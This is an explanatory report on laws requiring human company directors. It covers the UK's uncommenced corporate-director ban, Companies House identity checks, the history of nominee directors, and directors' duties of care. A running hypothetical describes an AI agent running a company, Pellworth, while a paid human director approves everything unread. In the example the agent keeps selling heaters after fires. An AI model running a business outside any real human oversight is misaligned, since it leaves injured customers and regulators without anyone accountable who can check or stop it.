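Someone investigating A would find B and C on its register of directors and would then have to ask about them in the islands. Anyone there can obtain a list of a company's directors on request. If a director is another company, its register entry gives details such as its registered office and place of incorporation, but the Act does not require the entry to name the humans behind it.

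### Directors, members and beneficial owners

A law may require a human director without requiring a human owner, or require a human owner without putting that person in charge. Delaware directors need not own shares unless the corporation's own rules require it. Singapore's Act expressly allows a company's only director to be its only member, but that person's duties as a director still come from holding the office, not from owning the shares.

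A beneficial owner is the human who ultimately owns or controls a company, whatever names appear on its register of members. The investor behind Pellworth is both its only member and its beneficial owner. If she transferred her shares to a British Virgin Islands company she owned, that company would become Pellworth's only member, but she would remain Pellworth's beneficial owner and Mr Marsh would remain its director.

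Registers of beneficial owners help officials find out who owns or controls a company. Singapore's Act covers them separately from the office of director, in a Part on registers of controllers, nominee directors and nominee shareholders, according to the contents list on Singapore Statutes Online. Listing the investor on such a register would let the authorities know whom to question about Pellworth, but it would not make her a director or oblige her to review anything the agent does.

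## Is the United Kingdom's ban on corporate directors in force?

Parliament passed a ban on corporate directors in 2015, but no government has brought it into force. A British company may still have other companies on its board, as long as it also has at least one human director. The ban is easy to mistake for current law because it appears in the official online text of the Companies Act, just below the one-human rule it would replace.

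### Why the government wanted a ban

By 2013 ministers thought the one-human rule in section 155 was not enough. They had promised at that year's G8 summit to make it clearer who owns and controls companies, and in July they asked for views on requiring every director to be human. According to BEIS's *Corporate Transparency and Register Reform* (2020), a consultation paper from what was then the business department, they concluded that directors should normally be individuals, but that the law should allow exceptions because some businesses had good reasons for using corporate directors.

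The main argument for a ban was that corporate directors can hinder criminal investigations. If a British company's director is itself a company registered offshore, investigators may struggle to find out who runs or owns that director. The government's impact assessment, BEIS's *Exceptions to prohibition of corporate directors set out in the SBEE Act* (2022), reports that corporate directors probably feature in about a quarter of the Serious Fraud Office's cases. It also cites a World Bank review of 213 cases of grand corruption. In 150 of them, at least one company or similar body hid who owned the money, and 26 of those 150 cases involved British companies or bodies.

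The World Bank's figures are evidence that corrupt people use companies, but not that they use corporate directors. The Serious Fraud Office's estimate is more relevant but rough, and a fraud may involve a corporate director without being easier to commit because of it.

BEIS also argued that corporate directors can weaken how a company is run, because no individual has to answer for the director's decisions. This concern is closer to the problem of an AI-run company, though a human straw director would not solve it.

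Businesses gave the government ordinary reasons for using corporate directors. A parent company with a seat on its subsidiary's board can send an engineer to one meeting and an accountant to the next. If the employee who attends the meetings leaves, a colleague can take over without a new filing. Someone is also always available to sign documents, even when a particular manager is travelling.

### What the ban would do

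Section 87 of the *Small Business, Enterprise and Employment Act 2015* would delete section 155 of the Companies Act and add sections 156A to 156C. Under section 156A, which contains the ban, nobody could become a director "unless the person is a natural person", and the appointment of a company would be void.

Making such an appointment would also be an offence. The company that made it, the company it tried to appoint, and every officer of either who was at fault could each be fined, with no stated upper limit in England and Wales. The section counts a shadow director as an officer for this purpose, so prosecutors could also charge somebody who had arranged the appointment from behind the scenes.

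A company could not use the ban to escape responsibility. Suppose Pellworth tried to appoint Tarn Boards Ltd to its board. Tarn would not become a director, but it might still act as one, or send Mr Marsh instructions that he usually followed. Section 156A preserves any liability Tarn would have for doing either, so Tarn could not defend itself by arguing that its appointment was illegal.

Under section 156C, existing corporate directors would automatically lose office the day after the ban had been in force for 12 months, unless an exception covered them. If a company failed to report the departure, the registrar would have to put a note on the public register.

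Every company must already have a human director, so any law-abiding private company would still have a director under the ban. A public company needs two directors and might have to appoint another. But if a board consists of Mr Marsh and a corporate director, the ban would leave Mr Marsh as the only director. The board would be easier to understand but no more likely to question an AI agent's proposals.

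Section 156B lets ministers make exceptions to the ban by regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve. Any such regulations must still require a company to have at least one human director.

### Missed dates and new consultations

The ban was originally due to start in October 2015 but was postponed to October 2016, according to the law firm Ashfords. In February 2016 another firm, K&L Gates, still expected that date, and its *Ban on Corporate Directors* (2016) told clients that existing corporate directors would have to go by October 2017. The government then did not start the ban in October 2016 either. The National Law Review noticed new wording, added without any announcement, on the website of Companies House, which keeps the British companies register.

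Part of the difficulty was deciding on the exceptions. In 2014 the government proposed to exempt companies listed on a stock market, companies in large groups, charitable companies, and companies that act as trustees of pension funds. The 41 respondents suggested seven more categories, including property management companies and members of the Lloyd's insurance market. Officials worried that the list would keep growing and that businesses would find it hard to follow.

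In March 2015 the government therefore consulted on a general test, under which a company could serve as a director if all its own directors were human and the country where it was registered listed them on a public register. Of 58 respondents, 45 thought this struck the right balance. The problem of the exceptions may explain the first postponement, but it does not explain the later years of delay well, because ministers by then had a simpler test that most respondents supported.

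BEIS consulted again in December 2020, and this time it proposed that the exception apply only if every human on the corporate director's board had first proved their identity to Companies House. Companies House had no system for checking directors' identities, and BEIS expected to need a new Act of Parliament and money to set one up. The change made the exception stricter, but it also tied a ban that Parliament had already passed to a much larger reform that still needed legislation.

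BEIS's *Corporate transparency and register reform* (2022), a white paper published in February, set out the government's final position and its plans for legislation. It proposed to turn Companies House from a largely passive recipient of information into an active gatekeeper. In the accompanying impact assessment, the government promised regulations on corporate directors as soon as there was parliamentary time.

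Corporate directors had meanwhile become less common. BEIS counted every directorship that a company or other legal body held in a British company:

| Date | Corporate directorships in companies |
|---|---|
| June 2013 | 47,200 |
| March 2018 | 39,500 |
| March 2020 | 36,700 |

In March 2020 corporate directors held about half of one per cent of all directorships, and 31,200 companies had at least one. BEIS asked why the number had fallen and received only a few answers. Two law firms attributed the fall to the coming ban. One said its clients wanted to avoid making changes later, and the other said clients were unsure whether the appointments would stay valid. A trade association added that some businesses were following countries that already forbade corporate directors, and that companies had begun choosing individuals with particular skills. BEIS thought both kinds of explanation were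 likely. If so, the ban was already changing who sat on boards even though it had not come into force, but these answers don't show by how much.

Cost does not explain the delay either. BEIS estimated that its preferred version would cost business a net £0.9 million a year. If the police, regulators and banks spend about £6 billion a year fighting financial crime, saving 0.02% of that would offset the cost. BEIS did not quantify the actual benefits, and it accepted that companies might find other ways to hide their involvement.

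### The 2023 Act does not contain the ban

The ban depends on powers that Parliament granted in 2015. People often make the understandable mistake of attributing it to the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, the large reform that followed the white paper. Shepherd and Wedderburn's *Out with the old, in with the… old* explains that the government promised, in a factsheet about the 2023 Act, to bring in its existing powers over corporate directors "in parallel". Gateley, another law firm, likewise says that the restriction relies on the 2015 powers and is not in the Act.

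The 2023 Act makes some changes to support the ban, although the ban has not yet come into force. It amends section 156C so that a corporate director that loses office under the ban, but carries on acting as a director or shadow director, remains liable for what it does. It makes the appointment of a disqualified director void, and it introduces the identity checks that the planned exception depends on.

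The date 4 March 2024 also causes confusion. An Act often comes into force in stages, when ministers make regulations to start particular provisions. The *Small Business, Enterprise and Employment Act 2015 (Commencement No. 8) Regulations 2024* started the relevant part of section 87 on that date, but only "for the purpose of bringing into force section 156B". Section 156B gives ministers the power to make exceptions to the ban, but the ban itself had not come into force.

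The online text of the *Companies Act 2006* includes all three new sections, with a footnote saying that they took effect on 4 March 2024 "for specified purposes". A reader who misses those three words could conclude that corporate directors have been illegal since then. The version that includes changes up to 17 August 2026 still has the same footnote and retains section 155.

The government has set no new start date. Companies House's transition plan, *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act*, updated on 5 August 2026, gives dates for many other reforms, some as late as April 2028. It lists the rules on corporate directors under a heading that begins "Following the implementation of restrictions", but gives no date for them. Law firms advising companies in 2026 give no date either. Mishcon de Reya describes the timing as unclear, and a guide on Mondaq says that a date is yet to be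 set.

The *Small Business, Enterprise and Employment Act 2015* requires the government to review the ban within five years of its coming into force, according to the Act's explanatory notes. Parliament passed the Act more than eleven years ago, but the ban is still not in force, so the five-year period has not started.

### The planned exception

Companies House expects that, once the ban starts, a company will be able to serve as a director only if it is a British body with legal personality and all of its own directors are humans who have verified their identity.

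The first condition reverses a 2020 proposal by BEIS to treat British and overseas companies alike, which was meant to avoid barriers to cross-border business. By 2022 BEIS had decided to exclude overseas companies because Companies House holds no information about who runs them.

This greatly changes how many companies the ban would affect. Using March 2020 figures, BEIS estimated that 62% of British companies with a corporate director could keep it. Of the roughly 11,900 that could not, about 9,800 had corporate directors that BEIS took to be foreign. Only about 2,000 would lose a British corporate director because that director's own board included another company. The estimates are somewhat uncertain because officials assumed that any corporate director they could not find on the British register was foreign.

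The exception would shorten the chains of companies that British law now allows. If company B were a director of company A, B could not have company C as a director, so at most one company would separate A from a human director. A also could not appoint two companies from the British Virgin Islands to outvote its human director.

A founder could still appoint two British companies for the same purpose. Each would need an entirely human board, but Mr Marsh, once verified, could be the sole director of both and also A's human director. An investigator could identify him within minutes and would then find that he had approved everything the software proposed.

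The ban would also not cover British limited liability partnerships (LLPs). An LLP is a separate legal person that its members own and may also run. Many law and accountancy firms are LLPs. An LLP does not need a human member, and about 21,000 had corporate members in 2020. BEIS decided against banning corporate members because they often supply the investment. It planned instead to require each one to name a director or manager with a verified identity.

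This is a substantial gap, because several of the scandals the white paper uses to justify reform involved partnerships. The foreign customers who moved suspicious money through Danske Bank's Estonian branch preferred to use LLPs registered in Britain. Someone who wanted software to run a business without a human director could also choose an LLP, and would probably have to give Companies House only the name of a human at one of its members.

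### What identity verification proves

Identity verification has progressed much faster than the ban. Since 18 November 2025, nobody has been able to form a British company until its proposed directors have verified their identity, and existing companies have been unable to appoint unverified directors. Existing directors had to verify when their company next filed its confirmation statement, an annual declaration that its details on the register are correct. The last of those deadlines fell in November 2026.

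A director can verify their identity online for free or through an authorised firm, such as an accountant or solicitor supervised under anti-money-laundering rules. People with significant control, the register's term for those who own or control a company, for example by holding more than 25% of its shares, must also verify their identity. Both Mr Marsh and the investor behind Pellworth must therefore do so.

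On 11 November 2026, 88.1% of companies had met the requirements linked to their confirmation statement, and another 11.4% were on a route to compliance or enforcement, according to Salvador's *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (2026). Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) adds that verification has led to more than 75,000 corrections to personal data. The agency wants every company to have complied, or to be on one of those routes, by the end of March 2027.

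The 12 million in Salvador's title are appointments, not people. Companies House expected to check just over 7 million individuals, many of whom hold more than one position. Mr Marsh will need to prove his identity only once for all 300 of his boards.

The checks make it harder for criminals to set up and control companies with fake or stolen identities, which is one of the aims listed in Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026). Before the checks, a company's registered director might not exist, or might not know that a stranger had used their name. Claimants and the police can now be more confident that a director is a real person they can sue or question. Linking all of a director's appointments to one verified identity should also make it easier to notice someone who sits on 300 boards.

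The white paper also predicted that verification would discourage people from hiding their ownership behind nominees. Verification may deter a nominee who would rather not have his real name attached to the business, but one who doesn't mind can pass the check using his own identity. If Pellworth's investor put her shares in a friend's name and the company reported the friend as its owner, the friend could verify his identity. Knowingly giving Companies House false information can lead to prison, according to the guide on Mondaq, but the identity check would not reveal that the investor was the real owner.

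Companies House also learns nothing from verification about how a director spends his time. Nobody asks Mr Marsh whether he has read Pellworth's accounts, understands what the AI agent does, or could switch it off. The result would be the same if he worked full time for Pellworth and overruled the agent every day.

Under section 167M, which the 2023 Act added to the Companies Act, an individual who acts as a director without verifying their identity commits an offence, and so does a company that lets this happen. There are no other consequences, and the unverified director's acts for the company remain valid.

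In September 2026 a London court convicted three directors in the first such prosecutions by the government's Insolvency Service. The fines ranged from £80 to £307 before costs, according to the Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026). One of the three had taken part in board decisions and signed the company's accounts before verifying her identity. Mr Marsh takes no part in decisions, but he commits no offence under section 167M once he has verified his identity.

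## What happened where the law required a human and nominees filled the post?

People rented out their names as company directors long before software could run a company. The history of these nominees is the best evidence of what a human-director rule achieves when a company appoints a director in name only. That evidence overrepresents cases that went wrong, because those are mainly the ones that police, courts and journalists look into.

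### How the client keeps control

A client who hires a stranger as director gives him control of the business on paper, but a nominee service returns the director's powers to the client through private documents that never go on the public register. *How the nominee trick works*, from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), describes three of these documents. ICIJ is a network of reporters that has exposed much of the offshore company trade.

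Suppose Pellworth's investor had found Mr Marsh through such a service. She would have paid a fee, and the service would have registered the company with Mr Marsh as director. He would then have signed a promise to act only on instructions. In 2010 Ian Taylor, whose family ran an agency in Vanuatu, signed a promise to "only act upon instruction from the beneficial owners".

Mr Marsh would also sign a general power of attorney, which authorises someone else to act in almost any matter. The investor could then open bank accounts, sign contracts and collect debts for the company without asking him. The power of attorney matters more than the promise, because even an obedient director can be slow to reply. In 2005 a nominee on the Caribbean island of Nevis gave a man in Moscow these powers over a company in the British Virgin Islands.

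The nominee then signs an undated letter of resignation. ICIJ describes it as a way for the nominee to avoid liability if trouble comes, presumably by filling in a date before the trouble began. If the investor keeps the letter, she can also use it to remove him whenever she likes.

Mr Marsh might also want an indemnity, a promise by the investor to pay any damages or legal costs he incurs as a director. An indemnity is useful only if the investor can be found and can pay, so a nominee whose client has taken care to be untraceable may never collect.

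As LoPucki noted, the law almost everywhere forbids directors to take orders in this way. But outsiders seldom see the documents. One agency in Surrey advertised that its nominee agreements and powers of attorney were confidential. ICIJ found that the more brazen nominees lived in places like Vanuatu and Nevis, where foreign authorities would struggle to reach them. They avoided the British Virgin Islands, where creditors might have been able to sue them.

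Two flatmates in east London, who were directors of more than 200 Russian-owned companies, said they had only ever signed one of the three documents, the undated resignation.

### The "Sark Lark"

Sark, a Channel island, had about 600 residents in the late 1990s. According to *Stamping out the Sark Lark* (Piggott, 1999), most of the adults were probably involved in the business of providing company directors, which brought in perhaps 10 to 15% of the island's income. The "lark" began in the 1980s, when companies with no presence on Sark bought addresses there. After the authorities outlawed that, islanders could still sell their services as directors. They offered owners secrecy and helped them claim that a company was managed outside the high-tax country where the owners lived.

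Philip Croshaw was the best known of these directors. By January 1999 he had lent his name to 3,378 companies, each of which paid between £50 and £400. One of them, a car hire firm called Oldham Vehicle Contracts, had collapsed owing £570,000. In *Official Receiver v Vass*, the High Court in Manchester disqualified Mr Croshaw from directing any British company. At the time, he held directorships or other positions in 1,312 other companies.

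Holding so many posts was not itself illegal. In remarks quoted in ICIJ's *‘Fatal Blow’ Against Sham Corporate Directors Not So Fatal After All*, Mr Justice Blackburne objected to taking on so many companies and then abandoning all responsibility for them. "The office of director is one which carries responsibilities," he said. The court in Manchester also convicted Mr Croshaw of five offences connected with another company, Invincible Industrial Chemicals, even though he had known nothing about its activities.

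Courts could therefore find and punish a straw director, but they were slow to do so, and 16 of his companies had already gone into some form of liquidation before the case. A ban also covers only the companies of the country that imposes it. When a court in Guernsey disqualified Mr Croshaw that June, he lost five directorships, and Piggott reports that he may have kept more than 2,000 in Dublin and the Isle of Man.

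The British government announced that it had struck "a fatal blow" against nominee directorships. It may have come close on Sark, where one director told Piggott that fewer than 100 islanders were still in the business after the Manchester ruling. But ICIJ later traced former Sark nominees to Cyprus, Dubai, Mauritius, Vanuatu and Nevis, and found that several had continued directing British companies from their new locations.

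Large collections of directorships have not disappeared from Britain either. In January 2025 a man who had directed more than 400 companies began a nine-year ban, according to the government's *Nine-year ban for director of more than 400 companies*. His business differed from Mr Croshaw's in that associated firms bought companies in financial distress and supplied them with new directors. No assets could be found for several of these companies. One case is little evidence of how common such people are, but it shows that a person could still accumulate hundreds of directorships before anyone stopped him.

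### The 2012 investigation

In November 2012 ICIJ, the *Guardian* and the BBC's *Panorama* published a joint investigation into nominee directors. The Center for Public Integrity's *Secrecy for Sale* (2012) reports that they found 28 people who fronted more than 21,500 companies. That is an average of nearly 770 each. The same article gives figures of some 20 nominees and 19,000 companies for one part of the research. The totals seem to include past directorships, so they probably overstate how many companies each person directed at one time.

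Sarah Petre-Mears, a 38-year-old from Bradford who had moved from Sark to Nevis, appeared in official records as controlling more than 1,200 companies. Her business partner, Edward Petre-Mears, was a director of at least 1,100 more. These figures come from KUNC's *The 38-Year-Old Woman Who Controls More Than 1,200 Companies* (2012), whose reporters had bought offshore companies to see how the trade worked. Their company's directors quit when the reporters asked to meet them.

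A few agencies supplied many of the nominees. Naked Capitalism's *At least half of the 21,500 companies* (2012) reports, from a search of the New Zealand register, that 16 of the nominees had worked closely with GT Group, the Taylor family's agency. Those 16 accounted for just under 11,000 of the companies. This suggests that a regulator could have reached much of the trade through a handful of firms, although GT Group may not have set up all of those companies.

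A lawyer for Jesse Hester, a former Sark resident whose agency worked with eight directors, told ICIJ that Mr Hester was a genuine director who could refuse to sign documents, change who controlled a bank account, and resign. Those are real powers, but a director needs to know something about a company to know when to refuse, and the eight had held 5,443 directorships between them in Britain and the British Virgin Islands.

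Vince Cable, then the business secretary, promised to review the industry, according to Tax Journal's *Offshore secrets* (2012). The following year, ministers proposed a ban on corporate directors, but it would have done little about these nominees because they were people, most of them British.

The trade was still operating in 2023. Finance Uncovered's *Seychelles secrets*, an investigation with the BBC and the Seychelles Broadcasting Corporation, found that Luther Denis, an IT worker who had never been to Britain, fronted 184 British firms. He received $250 a month. "We only sign papers but we do not take the decisions," he told reporters. On the day he registered a firm, he typically signed private agreements that gave control to its hidden owner, and an undated resignation.

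Mr Denis usually acted as a general partner, the partner who manages the firm, rather than as a director. Nominees linked to his agency set up 927 British firms, of which 832 were limited partnerships. English law normally makes a general partner liable for all the firm's debts, a much greater risk than a director takes on. One of his partnerships bought an ageing oil tanker, which ran aground near Odesa in November 2019. He had resigned eight months earlier, and leaked documents suggested that he had taken no interest in the firm's affairs. Ukrainian courts ordered the partnership to pay more than 10 million hryvnias for the clean-up and salvage. It has since dissolved, and reporters could not establish whether it paid.

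Mr Denis had unlimited liability but still did not act as a manager. He was paid $250 a month, so he could not have paid for the wreck of a tanker, and he may not have realised that anyone might ask him to.

### A New Zealand company and an arms flight

On 11 December 2009 a cargo plane flying from North Korea stopped in Bangkok to refuel. Its papers listed parts for oil-drilling equipment and gave Iran as the destination. Thai police found 35 tonnes of weapons on board, including rockets and surface-to-air missiles. A United Nations embargo barred North Korea from exporting these weapons.

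*Mapping the Labyrinth* (Danssaert, Finardi and Johnson-Thomas, 2010) traces the companies involved. A firm in the United Arab Emirates owned the plane, and a Georgian airline operated it. The airline leased the plane to SP Trading, a New Zealand company less than five months old, which chartered it to Union Top Management, a Hong Kong company.

Both SP Trading and Union Top Management had a human name on the register. Union Top Management, the Hong Kong company, listed Dario Cabreros Garmendia of Barcelona as its director, but Spanish authorities told the researchers that no such person existed. SP Trading's only director, Lu Zhang, was real and easy to find. An identity check like the one Britain now requires should have exposed Mr Garmendia, but Ms Zhang would have passed it.

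According to the High Court of New Zealand's *Lu Zhang v Ministry of Economic Development* (2011), Ms Zhang was an office manager at a firm owned by Geoffrey Taylor, Ian's father. The firm sold ready-made companies abroad, and she served as their local director. ICIJ's *Inside the shell* instead describes her as a Burger King employee who accepted about NZ$20 for each directorship. Sources also disagree about how many companies she directed. The court dealt with 74, while Woods (2010), in *The exposed nominee*, counted 78 besides SP Trading.

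The more important disagreement is about what she did. Danssaert and colleagues write that she signed the lease of the plane. The court found that GT's associated business had passed on control of SP Trading without her knowledge, and that she knew nothing of what the company did. The Ministry of Economic Development's *Company Registration Processes* (2010) says that SP Trading's nominee director had signed a power of attorney giving two people control of the company. These accounts are consistent if she signed whatever her employer gave her. In that case, she signed the document that transferred control but could not have told anyone who had received it.

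The authorities did prosecute her, but for writing her office address on 74 forms that asked for her home address. She pleaded guilty to 74 charges of making false statements, each carrying up to five years in prison or a fine of up to NZ$200,000. The first judge convicted her but imposed no further penalty, and she lost her appeal against the conviction itself. Mr Justice Asher was certain that the weapons would have been flown whichever address she had given, and he noted that nobody else had been prosecuted over the flight. Thailand had arrested and charged the crew but eventually deported them.

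### The residence rule that followed

New Zealand law already barred companies from being directors, but it did not yet require any director to live in the country. After the flight, officials considered adding this requirement. In their 2010 analysis, they acknowledged the difficulty that SP Trading had already had a resident director.

They recommended it anyway because, like Singapore's government, they wanted somebody local to hold accountable, and they hoped the prospect of liability would deter criminals. Australian officials said they saw little abuse of Australian companies by foreigners and credited their residence rule, though the ministry admitted this evidence was anecdotal.

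The government's 2011 bill offered companies a cheaper alternative, a resident agent who would answer official requests but not run the company. Officials soon turned against the idea. The Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment's *Enhancements to the Companies and Limited Partnerships Acts to reduce misuse* argued that an agent would have no obligation to know much about the company and every reason to know as little as possible. The ministry reasoned that a director, who owes the company duties, would need to know what it was doing.

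The ministry also reported on 341 New Zealand companies that foreign police and other agencies had asked about because they suspected the companies of involvement in crime. Of these, 330 had no director living in New Zealand. By contrast, less than 1% of all registered companies had no director living in either New Zealand or Australia.

However, the law had not required these companies to have a resident director, so the figure does not show what criminals would do once they had to find one. The ministry expected some to hire "proxy" directors, who would sign away their powers, and knew of residents willing to serve for very little money. It thought the rule would still work, because proxies would be more exposed to liability than agents, and because prosecutions and bans would gradually discourage them.

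The rule took effect for new companies in May 2015. That December the registrar struck off 2,433 companies that had no qualifying director, according to the New Zealand Law Society's *Registrar of Companies looks at Companies Register changes*. This was more than half of the roughly 4,200 companies the ministry had expected the rule to affect. The rule plainly had more than a clerical effect, although some of the companies struck off had probably been dormant and their owners could register elsewhere.

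The journalist Gareth Vaughan reported in about 2017 that foreign-controlled companies were gaining entry through nominees in Australia, who also satisfy the residence test. Ron Pol, a political scientist Vaughan interviewed, said that if the rule was meant to deter criminals, it was "an exercise in futility from the start" because SP Trading would have complied with it.

In a 2021 assessment of New Zealand, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, found that nominees could provide resident directors for overseas customers, in a passage quoted by interest.co.nz. FATF's *New Zealand's measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2021) warned that loopholes involving nominees and hidden owners could undermine the country's precautions. On its page *Nominee director service in New Zealand*, the vendor Tetra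 Consultants offers a director who will satisfy the residence test "without the nominee interfering in the day-to-day operations". This describes a straw director almost exactly, though an advertisement proves only that somebody is selling the service.

The government next treated nominees as a warning sign. Regulations that the New Zealand Government (2021) made that June require businesses covered by the money-laundering law, such as banks, to find out whether a corporate customer has nominee directors and to make enhanced checks if it does. A criminal can still hire a resident as a nominee for a small fee, but the company may then find it harder to open a bank account. The Cambridge political scientist Jason Sharman told Vaughan that a shell company is often not much use without one.

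Pol's verdict is too harsh if the rule's aim was to clear the register of companies with no local contact. But he is right that the rule could not have prevented the case that prompted it. It is harder to say how much crime the rule prevented, because another company with a hired director may replace one that the registrar strikes off.

### What providers ask their clients

Sharman, Michael Findley and Daniel Nielson had studied the firms that sell companies by posing as consultants who wanted an untraceable one. They sent more than 7,400 emails to some 3,700 providers in 182 countries. Their book *Global Shell Games* (2014) reports that in nearly half of the replies the provider did not ask for proper identification, and in about a fifth it asked for none at all. Providers in well-known tax havens followed the international rules more often than those in rich countries such as the United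 States.

The experiments tested whether providers would find out who their client was, not whether their nominees would supervise the company. But a provider that never learns who is giving the instructions cannot tell the director it supplies, and neither of them can tell the police.

Sharman later set up companies himself in Britain, Australia and New Zealand, and described the process to Vaughan. New Zealand asked for scans of his passport because he was a foreigner. Australia asked fewer questions and charged less. Britain had no identity checks at the time, and he compared setting up a company there to buying a book from Amazon. He thought licensing the firms that sell companies to foreigners would probably help more than a central register of owners.

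Most of these firms' customers are not criminals. Sharman told Vaughan that legitimate people use the vast majority of companies for legitimate purposes. A foreign parent company may need a local director for its subsidiary. The New Zealand ministry also cited companies that exist only to hold patents or to stop others from using a name. Directors of such companies have little to decide, so a low fee is reasonable. ICIJ accepts that nominees can be useful for preparing ready-made companies that a buyer takes over later.

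Some customers want privacy for reasons that are harder to assess. Ian Taylor told ICIJ that some clients faced discrimination because of their nationality, that others had jealous relatives, and that only "a small handful" of his companies had been misused. Intelligence services have been customers too. ICIJ's *Faux Corporate Directors Stand in for Fraudsters, Despots and Spies* describes a suspected Russian spy whose company did no business for ten years, and reports that the CIA used the same network of services when it built a secret prison in Lithuania.

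### Does the director lead to the owner?

Even a passive director can in principle tell investigators who hired him, but the hiring usually goes through an agency, and investigators often identify no one beyond it.

Ms Zhang was easy to trace to the Taylors, who employed her. GT Group then said that it had set up SP Trading for a professional client in Britain, and that this client was responsible for knowing its own customer. Woods points out that the statement GT Group passed on did not even identify the British client. Danssaert and colleagues traced the Hong Kong side of the deal through two more companies to a third in the British Virgin Islands, but found no further names.

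Pol says that the arms traffickers were never found, but investigators did learn more about the network behind the flight. According to NK News, an inquiry by the United Nations and several governments, completed four years after the flight, revealed new details of the network, including dozens of shell companies with links to at least 16 countries. A director who had known her own company's business could have told investigators part of this much sooner.

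Mr Denis also pointed to his agency when reporters found him. They learned who was behind 60 of his firms only through the Pandora Papers, a leak of almost 12 million files from offshore service providers, which contained the private agreements and copies of owners' passports. The agency's founder said that much of what the reporters told her about these firms was new to her, and that she had passed it on to the Seychelles authorities.

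In both cases, the useful records were those that transferred control: the power of attorney, the side agreement, and the client's passport. An investigator with the legal power to demand them from the agency would hardly need the director. A human-director rule helps mainly by giving investigators a person who can tell them which agency to ask.

### Hiring a director for software

In the documented cases, the nominees' clients were humans or companies run by humans. But an AI agent that can advertise for café staff, as the one in Stockholm did, can also write to a company that rents out directors. The agencies that ICIJ questioned said they checked their clients' identities. An AI agent has no passport, so it would need a human's cooperation to pass a proper check, but a careless agency might never notice that its client was an AI.

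An AI agent could not hold a power of attorney either, because the law does not treat software as a person. Pellworth could easily get around this. The investor could hold the power of attorney herself and give the agent the password to the bank account. Or Mr Marsh could authorise the agent to make payments, which would leave no secret document to find.

The nominee trade shows fairly clearly that people will take the title of director for very little money and leave the decisions to others. Mr Croshaw, Ms Zhang and Mr Denis did so in different countries and decades, under different rules. The arrangement did not depend on who made the decisions, so a nominee who signs whatever an agency sends him would presumably sign what an AI agent sends him too. Serving many companies might even be easier, since software can prepare the papers for hundreds at once.

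The record is a poorer guide to why owners would want a nominee director. Most clients in these investigations were hiding, but many owners of AI-run companies will have nothing to hide and will hire a human only because the law requires one. They resemble the foreign firms with harmless New Zealand subsidiaries, about which the investigations provide the least information. Such owners might be willing to appear on the register and answer phone calls.

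But where nominees filled the post, somebody else always knew the business. The tanker's owner knew she had bought a ship, even if Mr Denis took no interest in it. Pellworth's investor has left the agent unsupervised, so an investigator who looked beyond Mr Marsh and found her might learn only what she had hoped the agent would do. The agent's records, if someone has kept them, could be more informative than either person. They could show which supplier it chose, what information it had about the heaters and when it received news of the first fire, but not that any human had considered whether to keep selling the heaters.

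## What does the law expect of a director who signs what others decide?

Under the *Companies Act 2006*, a nominee who privately promises to act only on instructions still owes the company all of a director's duties. British law does not reduce these duties for directors who are badly paid or whom everyone expects to be passive. Courts have often found passive directors in breach, but some ultimately paid nothing.

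### Judgment and care

Section 173 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires a director to "exercise independent judgment". The government's notes to the Act say that directors must not subordinate their powers to the will of others, by delegation or otherwise, unless the company's constitution allows it. RPC's *Oscars 2026*, a law firm's guide to directors' duties, explains that directors can still rely on advice if they use their own judgment in deciding whether to follow it. Mr Marsh could therefore agree with Pellworth's agent every time, provided he had thought about each proposal that came to him as director.

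Section 173 has two exceptions. A director may follow an agreement that the company has properly made, even if it restricts his future choices, and he may act in any way that the company's constitution authorises. Pellworth's investor could use the second exception by adding a clause to the constitution that lets the director adopt whatever the agent decides. Mr Marsh would then have a good argument that he was not breaching the section.

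The clause would not help him under section 174, which requires reasonable care, skill and diligence and has no such exception. The minimum standard is the care that a reasonably diligent person would take in that director's role. If the director has more knowledge or experience than the role calls for, the standard rises to match. Mr Marsh's ignorance of household goods would be no defence, and if he were a retired fire-safety engineer, a court would expect more of him over the heaters.

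The leading English statement of a director's duty to supervise delegated work comes from *Re Barings plc (No 5)*, a case about the former directors of a bank that a single trader had ruined. The Cayman Islands Court of Appeal set out Mr Justice Jonathan Parker's three rules from that case in *Weavering Macro Fixed Income Fund Limited v Peterson and Ekstrom* (2015). First, directors must keep up enough knowledge of the business to do their job. Second, they may delegate particular tasks to people below them and trust those people to a reasonable extent, but must still supervise the work. Third, how much they must supervise depends on the facts, including the director's role.

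In *Dovey v Cory* (1901), the House of Lords did not hold a bank director liable for relying on a manager and a chairman who were deceiving him. Lord Halsbury said that the business of life could not go on if people could not trust those whose job was to attend to the details. But in *Re Westmid Packing Services*, Lord Woolf distinguished proper delegation, which is often necessary, from "total abrogation of responsibility", which the law does not permit.

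### Directors who did nothing

Directors owe these duties to the company, so a family whose house burns down cannot sue Mr Marsh for breaching them. Pellworth can sue him, but while it is solvent the investor effectively decides whether it does, and she has no complaint about his passivity. Companies usually bring such claims after they fail and someone else takes charge.

*Francis v. United Jersey Bank*, decided by the Supreme Court of New Jersey in 1981, concerned Lillian Pritchard, a director of her family's reinsurance brokerage. The brokerage held large sums belonging to clients, and after her husband died, her sons took more than $10 million of that money. *The Story of Francis v. United Jersey Bank* (Kesten and Kraakman, 2025) describes her as elderly, ill and affected by alcohol, and says that she had become a director to accommodate her husband and knew nothing of the thefts.

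The court nevertheless held her estate liable. A director had to understand at least the basics of the business and keep informed about its finances, and being a "dummy director" was no defence. The company's short annual statements recorded the sons' withdrawals as loans to shareholders, so she could have discovered the problem by reading them. Kesten and Kraakman think this good story has made bad law. It is debatable whether a sick woman's protests would have stopped her sons, though she could also have gone to a lawyer.

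English judges disagreed over the same problem in *Lexi Holdings v Luqman*. The managing director of a lending company stole from it while his two sisters, who were also directors, did nothing. They knew he had convictions for dishonesty but did not tell the rest of the board. The trial judge rejected the claim against them because the company had not proved that their inaction caused the losses, according to *UK* (2008), a post on the Corporate Law and Governance blog. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in 2009. CMS's *Directors’ fiduciary duties* reports the conclusion that the thefts would have been prevented or would not have happened if each sister had done her duty. Crowell & Moring's *It Wasn't Me!* (2009) notes that courts had previously been reluctant to hold directors liable for a colleague's wrongdoing because it was hard to prove that an omission caused the loss.

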